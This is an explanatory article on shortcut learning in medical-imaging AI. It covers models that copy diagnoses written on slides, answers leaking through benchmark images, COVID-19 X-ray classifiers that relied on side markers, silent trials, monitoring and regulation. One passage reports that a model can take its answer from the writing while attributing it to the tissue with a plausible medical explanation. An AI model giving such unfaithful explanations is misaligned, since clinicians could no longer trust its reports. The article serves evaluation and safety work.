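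A real second reading creates extra work, because 190 of the 230 disagreements are the model's own errors and somebody has to look into them. A hospital may reasonably decide that such a model isn't worth using. But if it tests the two models only on slides with notes, it will choose the one that copies the notes.

A human pathologist can compare the note with the tissue and notice a contradiction. Clusmann's team considered their tasks fairly easy for pathologists but didn't test pathologists on the falsely marked slides. A confidently worded note can sway people too, so we can't tell from the study how much better pathologists would do than the models.

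Staff can enter earlier findings as separate text, like the reason for referral, and leave them out when they want an independent reading. But the model may give this text too much weight, as the chest X-ray results show.

### Reporting accuracy with and without writing

Developers can extend the paired edit test to three versions of each image, as Clusmann's team did: one without writing, one with a correct note and one with a false note. They should report accuracy for each version and how often the answer matches the false note, which separates copying from other errors. A case number the same size as the note makes a good control. The images need to be at the resolution the model will receive in use, because Paul and colleagues found that writing had much less effect once software had shrunk it too far.

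An overall accuracy score can hide the fact that a model is copying written diagnoses. Suppose a model is right on 60% of slides with no readable diagnosis and on every slide that has one. If 12% of the slides carry a readable diagnosis, its overall accuracy is 64.8%, which few people would find suspicious.

Developers can also keep the text and change the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues did this with 2,548 yes-or-no questions in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), replacing each X-ray with one that reversed the correct answer. One model answered yes whatever the image. Four others did use the image, but after the swap they still gave about half of their originally correct answers, which were now wrong. A medical model given only the questions scored 55.3%, higher than two of the models that were also given the X-rays.

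Asking a model to explain its answer does not replace these tests. Clusmann and colleagues warn that a model can take its answer from the writing but attribute it to the tissue, and even add a convincing medical explanation.

If a model follows the writing, the hospital can cover it before the model receives the image, with the methods for removing pen marks.

### Answers in benchmark images

Many teams compare vision-language models on public sets of test questions, called benchmarks, whose images can contain the answers. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched six collections of multiple-choice questions about medical images and found 4,122 questions with visible text in the image. In 172 of them, the text overlapped with the correct answer, and in 65 it revealed or strongly suggested the answer. The researchers relied mainly on an AI model, GPT-5.4, for these judgements,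 so the counts are approximate.

A caption that names only the correct diagnosis is a leak if the model is supposed to make that diagnosis from the image. Text that matches the correct answer isn't a leak if the question requires a measurement shown in the image, or if the image names several of the possible answers equally clearly.

Only 15 of the 65 images could be edited without making them medically invalid or redesigning the question. Wang and colleagues recommend removing or redesigning the others. Because there are so few leaks, cleaning the images won't change a benchmark's overall score much, but it matters for a small test set or one with many questions from the same source.

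Arrows and circles seem to matter less than words. The researchers tested 16 model configurations on 200 images before and after removing these marks. Average accuracy fell by 1.8 percentage points in the most affected family of models and rose slightly in another. This makes sense, because an arrow shows where to look but not which disease is present. Some models' explanations often referred to the arrows, but those models did almost as well without them, so a reference to a mark doesn't prove that the model relied on it.

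The questions themselves were a much larger source of clues. Thirteen configurations of openly available models averaged 62.6% with the images and 54.0% without them. Wang and colleagues therefore want benchmark publishers to report scores for the full question, the question without the image, the answer options alone, and the image with only the options. They also ask publishers to record where each image came from, which clues they found in it and what they changed.

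## Deciding whether a model is ready for patients

A hospital that wants to use a diagnostic model usually has to judge it by the developer's test scores, most of which come from scans much like the training scans. Two other tests are closer to real use. An external test uses scans from sources that played no part in the model's development. A silent trial runs the model on current patients' scans without showing its output to their clinicians.

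### The external test

Most of the 705 studies that Phuntsho and colleagues reviewed had no confirmed external test, and only 10 reported on calibration (whether a score of 0.2 means a one-in-five chance of disease) or on the model's uncertainty.

When models are tested externally, they usually score lower. *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care* cites a review of radiology models in which 81% of published external validations showed a decline, and about a quarter showed a large one, of at least 0.10 in AUC. A decline doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut, because the new hospital may have different patients, diagnose the disease by a different standard or store its files differently.

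A good result at one outside hospital may not hold at the next. Corrections for demographic shortcuts also often fail at other hospitals, so MIT researchers advise hospitals to test any model developed elsewhere on their own data (Trafton, *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*).

### COVID-19 models at new hospitals

The best-known external test of a suspected shortcut involved chest X-ray models from 2020, many of which seemed to detect COVID-19 almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) tested such models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The COVID-19 X-rays used to train them had often come from a different source than the other X-rays. Most developers had published instructions for building their models rather than the trained networks, so the team built its own versions, which numbered in the hundreds according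 to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

The researchers assembled two datasets. Dataset I imitated the published work. Dataset II was meant to be fairer, because all its films came from one region of Spain and one research team had published them.

| | Dataset I | Dataset II |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 collection | 408 films from scientific papers and websites | 1,596 films from several hospitals in the Valencia region |
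| Comparison films | 112,120 from the NIH | 96,270 from one hospital in Valencia |
| AP views in the COVID-19 collection | 26% | 58.1% |
| AP views among the comparison films | 40% | 4.7% |

In an AP view, the X-rays enter through the chest instead of the back. Technologists often use it for patients who are too ill for the usual position.

DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each of two datasets and tested them on both. One group's AUC fell from 0.992 on its own dataset to 0.76 on the other, and the second group's fell from 0.995 to 0.70. The Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington, describes this as accuracy falling by half. More precisely, the AUC above the chance level of 0.5 fell by about half for the first group and 60% for the second.

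The researchers had expected Dataset II to contain fewer shortcuts, but networks trained on it also did badly on other data. One reason may be the AP views. In Dataset II, classifying by view alone gives an AUC of ½ + ½ (0.581 − 0.047), or about 0.77. In Dataset I, AP views are less common in the COVID-19 collection than among the other films, so a network that had learned to associate them with COVID-19 would make errors.

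DeGrave and colleagues also considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks showed the same drop, so network size did not explain it. The drop also remained when the researchers counted a Valencia film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. This check mattered because the films from scientific papers probably showed unusually clear cases, whereas some Valencia patients with a positive laboratory test may have had normal lungs.

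### Finding the markers and the writing

The heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also highlighted side markers, arrows, the corners of the film, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. Highlighting is weak evidence that a network uses a mark, so the edits that followed matter more.

The team first trained generative networks to make COVID-negative films look COVID-positive and the reverse. The networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also frequently added or removed side markers and writing, and changed the brightness of the borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered films to the opposite class, so they must have been responding to something the networks had changed. This experiment can't establish whether that was the lungs or the markers.

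The researchers then edited single features by hand. They swapped the side markers between a COVID-19 film and a negative film. On another negative film, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to appear in COVID-19 films. The table shows the published results converted to probabilities.

| Edit | Probability of COVID-19 before | After |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 film with the negative film's marker | 99.995% | 98.8% |
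| Negative film with the COVID-19 film's marker | 0.0001% | 49.8% |
| Negative film with the shoulders moved up | 0.001% | 0.8% |

As a control, the researchers made the same kind of edit to 1,000 random patches of the same size. Editing the marker and the shoulders had significantly larger effects. In the second row, editing a small marker moved the network's prediction from nearly certain to uncertain. But at a threshold of 50%, none of the three edits would have changed the classification, and each row describes a single film. The edits show that markers and position influence the network, but not how often they determine a diagnosis.

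### Shortcuts that work at both hospitals

DeGrave and colleagues argue that external data alone can't show that a model is sound, because some shortcuts also work at the new hospital. The difference in shoulder position appeared in both of their datasets, and networks could recognise the patient's sex and the view in both. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both places, using sex as a clue would still raise a network's score in the external test.

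If AP views had been as unevenly distributed in Dataset I as in Dataset II, a network that recognised only the view would have had an AUC of 0.77 on both datasets, about the same as the better of the two real external results.

The researchers conclude that less than half of their networks' performance came from signs of disease. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of the remaining AUC came from shortcuts that were still present.

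To make it harder for a model to pass the external test by using a shortcut, a hospital or regulator can choose test hospitals whose practices differ from those of the training hospitals, such as one that X-rays nearly all its patients in the same position, and ask for the AUC within each hospital. It can also run the subgroup and paired edit tests on the external scans to check whether the model still responds to marks.

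### The review of COVID-19 models

*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) retested published models on data from several hospitals, and its results contradict many of the original AUCs above 0.90. It also cites a 2021 review by Roberts and colleagues of machine-learning models for COVID-19 on X-rays and CT scans. They found 2,212 papers from the first nine months of 2020, of which 62 passed their screening for relevance and quality. They judged none of the models in these papers to be of potential clinical use.

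Shortcuts were one of several reasons, along with small samples and poor documentation. Sixteen of the 62 studies used a pneumonia collection of children's X-rays for comparison. Forty-eight tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data. One team claimed an external test without realising that the test collection included its training data, so a hospital should also ask where the external scans came from.

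According to the Allen School, DeGrave thinks clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent. There is evidence that several hospitals had installed at least one of them, COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### Running a silent trial

In a silent trial, the model has to receive each scan at the same point as it would in normal use. For a model that supports the first reading, this is after the machine sends the image and before anyone measures, annotates or signs it. Running the model every night on the day's archive would be easier, but doctors may have signed the scans by then, so the trial images could contain the same sign-off marks as the training data.

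The hospital fixes the model version and the threshold in advance. For every scan, it saves the score, the time and the exact file the model received. It then waits for the diagnosis, which the treating doctors reach without seeing the score, and compares sensitivity, specificity and AUC with the developer's figures.

Saving the file also lets the hospital run the model later on the archived version of the same scan and compare the two scores. This is a paired edit test in which staff made the edits during their normal work. If scores for cancer patients rise after sign-off, the model is responding to something that people added. As a control for changes caused by storage alone, the hospital can send some unmarked scans through the archive and score them again.

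Some faults appear long before any diagnosis is available. The signature detector from the invented collection of 10,000 scans had a test sensitivity of 98% and specificity of 97%, so it should flag about 4% of new patients if 1% have cancer. On unsigned scans, it flags nobody. If the model were as good as the developer claims, the chance of it flagging none of the first 200 patients would be only about 0.03%.

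Measuring sensitivity takes much longer. At a cancer rate of 1%, the hospital needs about 10,000 patients to collect 100 cancers, and even then the 95% confidence interval around an estimated sensitivity of 90% extends about 6 percentage points either way. Patients whose cancers the doctors miss are counted as healthy until they develop symptoms, so the hospital has to follow patients for some time after the scan.

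Evidence from other kinds of models suggests that silent trials are worthwhile. *DEPLOYR* describes a silent trial of 12 models that predict laboratory results from patients' records. The models' AUCs were generally several percentage points lower than in tests on old data. One possible reason is that some information appeared to be available in the database but wasn't accessible in the live system. The researchers recommend basing the final decision on figures from the silent trial.

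A silent trial can't show whether a model helps anyone. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that such a trial can test accuracy, speed and compatibility with the hospital's data, but can't directly show that the model reduces workload, because nobody sees its output. Showing a benefit requires a later study in which doctors see the output.

The term "silent trial" also covers very different practices. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 of these trials published between 2015 and 2025, and no formal guidelines for conducting them. Nearly all reported measures such as the AUC, but far fewer checked the model's output against what was actually wrong with the patients at that site. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), one of the researchers describes the lack of guidance as concerning. A hospital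 that receives a silent-trial report should therefore ask when the model processed the scans and how the team established the diagnoses.

### A kidney model that flagged everyone

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which swollen kidneys in infants have an obstruction that will need surgery. From August to December 2020, a research team recorded the model's predictions at clinic visits without showing them to the treating doctors.

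| Test | Kidneys | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the development data | Not stated | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 523 | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same scans, saved in the original file format | 523 | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 711 | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged every kidney. The confidence interval for the AUC ran from 0.50 to 0.50, which suggests that nearly every image got the same score. Compared with the development data, the patients were younger and right kidneys made up a different share of the obstructed kidneys, but adding age and kidney side as inputs raised the AUC only to 0.51.

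The main cause was the file format. The development images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before running the model, the AUC rose to 0.84. JPEG compression leaves faint traces that the model may have come to depend on, or the software may have read brightness values differently in the two formats.

This shows that an invisible acquisition artefact can disable a model that passed its development test. It doesn't prove that the model had learned a shortcut, because there is no sign that the format differed between obstructed and other kidneys.

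The team had tested several repairs on the scans from the first trial, so the AUC of 0.84 could be slightly too high. The second trial is better evidence because it used newly collected scans. The AUC was similar for the three main manufacturers' machines, between 0.89 and 0.93. Even so, based on the published figures, about four in five kidneys the final model flagged did not need surgery, so doctors would still have to investigate most alarms further.

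### Monitoring after release

A model that passes a silent trial can fail later because the hospital changes. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, reports that performance can decline as patients, scanners and workflows change. It also finds that recommendations for monitoring leave much unspecified, including what to measure, how bad a result must be before someone acts, and who is responsible.

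The share of scans that the model flags is the easiest figure to monitor, because it requires no diagnosis. If a model normally flags 4% of 1,000 scans a week, the standard error is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000), or about 0.6 percentage points. A weekly share below about 2% or above 6% is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. The hospital should also calculate the share for each machine and department, because a new scanner in one department may hardly affect the overall share.

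Someone also has to check the scans for new marks, which new software and new staff can introduce. The radiology department can log changes in software and staff, and repeat the inventory of marks on a small sample of scans every few months. If a new mark appears, a paired edit test shows whether the model reacts to it.

A model can look better because the hospital changed when it runs. Suppose the hospital starts running the signature detector after sign-off instead of before. Its measured sensitivity rises to 98%, but it now only reports what doctors have already confirmed. An unexplained improvement therefore deserves the same investigation as a decline.

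Sensitivity is harder to monitor than in the silent trial because doctors can now see the model's output. They may look less carefully at patients the model clears, and any cancer they miss then counts as a correct result for the model. To limit this, the hospital can have radiologists read a random sample of cleared scans without knowing the model's score. *Validation is not enough* compares performance before release, in the first six months and afterwards, and a hospital could use the same periods for its reports.

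### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions from regulation as a medical device. The exemption does not cover software intended to analyse medical images, according to Mondaq's *“Deregulation” On The Menu* (2026).

The most relevant document on AI in medical devices is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which covers a product's whole life and what its manufacturer should submit. It was still a draft in July 2026, marked "Not for implementation", and an FDA agenda lists the final version among its lower-priority topics. The agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software in January 2026. A hospital should therefore not take a product's presence on the US market as evidence that someone has tested it for shortcuts.

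The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers planned changes to a model. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes the changes and how it will test them, so that it doesn't need a new application for each one. Hospitals should ask for this plan, because a retrained model can pick up a new shortcut.

The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on August 18 about models that generate text, such as vision-language models, and is asking for comments. One idea is a "competency assessment" modelled on the training of doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in the clinic. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper sets no current requirements. If the idea becomes policy, the benchmark images will need to be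 checked for writing that reveals the answer.

The European Union's AI Act deals with training data more directly. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to document where their data came from and how they prepared it, examine it for possible biases, and take account of the setting in which people will use the system. A dataset whose cancer cases all come from one hospital should be hard to defend under this article, although the article does not name marks or shortcuts. These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices.

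Hospitals in England have their own safety standard for new health software, DCB0160. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a hospital trust that first ran its model without showing the output to radiologists, then used the findings to prepare its safety case for this standard.

### What reporting standards ask for

Researchers and journals use checklists to report and assess studies of medical models. TRIPOD+AI covers prediction models in general and includes items on the sources and dates of the data and how the researchers prepared it. CLAIM is specific to medical imaging and also includes an item on how they prepared the images. In the review by Roberts and colleagues, 215 deep-learning papers on COVID-19 failed the check against CLAIM, and 125 of them did not adequately describe how the images were prepared.

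PROBAST, which PROBAST+AI updates, is a tool for judging a study's risk of bias. One of its questions is whether all the predictors will be available when people use the model, which is close to the rule that inputs must predate the decision. But answering that question requires a list of predictors. The COVID-19 reviewers could not assess the predictors in 38 of their 62 papers because the networks had extracted unknown features from the images.

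Researchers can answer all of these questions fully without reporting how many of their cancer scans carry ink, so hospitals need to ask about marks separately.

### An acceptance file for an imagined model

Suppose a clinic sees women with breast symptoms, about 5% of whom have cancer, and is considering a model that marks mammograms for urgent reading. The model would run before the radiologist opens the image. The table lists the evidence the clinic could collect. The thresholds and results are illustrative, and a real clinic would set its own thresholds with its radiologists before seeing any results.

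| Evidence | Passing result | Failing result | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point of use | Reads the unmarked image before anyone opens it | "For use with mammograms" | Developer; clinic confirms |
| Origin of the training scans | Every source has women with and without cancer | Cancers from a hospital, healthy women from a screening service | Developer |
| Inventory of marks | 300 patients per class and source, two recorders who don't know the diagnoses | A list from memory | Developer; clinic for its own scans |
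| Data checks | AUC below 0.60 from file data and with the breast hidden | 0.85 with the breast hidden, without an explanation | Developer |
| Subgroup test | Sensitivity 90% with skin markers and 89% without, 200 cancers in each group | 94% and 70%, or no unmarked cancers | Developer |
| Paired edit test | Marker flips at most 2 points more decisions than the control edit | 15 points more | Developer; independent tester repeats it |
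| External test | AUC at least 0.85 within each of three new hospitals | 0.93 for all hospitals pooled, no separate figures | Independent tester |
| Silent trial | 88 of 100 cancers caught, about the expected share flagged | Nobody flagged among the first 200 women | Clinic |
| Monitoring plan | Named person, monthly figures, written rule for switching off | "Annual review" | Clinic and developer |

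The number of patients matters as much as the percentages. With 200 cancers in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the one-point gap in the subgroup test runs from about −5 to 7 percentage points, so the clinic can rule out a gap of 10 points. With 20 in each group, the interval would run from about −18 to 20, and the clinic could rule out very little. In the silent trial, detecting 88 of 100 cancers gives an interval of roughly 82% to 94%. The trial would need about 2,000 women to include 100 cancers.

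Missing evidence counts as a failure, but a commercial developer may refuse to disclose its training data. Without that data, the clinic can't repeat the data checks, though it can still run the subgroup test, the paired edit test and the silent trial itself. To make up for the missing checks, it should ask for more cancers without marks in the subgroup test and an external test at more hospitals.

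Some failures are easier to fix than others. If the model reacts to skin markers, the developer can retrain it, or the clinic can use it only on images without markers, as long as the clinic can reliably identify those images. If the scans of cancers and of healthy women came from separate sources, the developer needs new training scans.

A failed silent trial may have a simple cause, such as the file format in the kidney study. Once the developer fixes it, the clinic should repeat the paired edit test and run a second silent trial on new patients, with the same thresholds.
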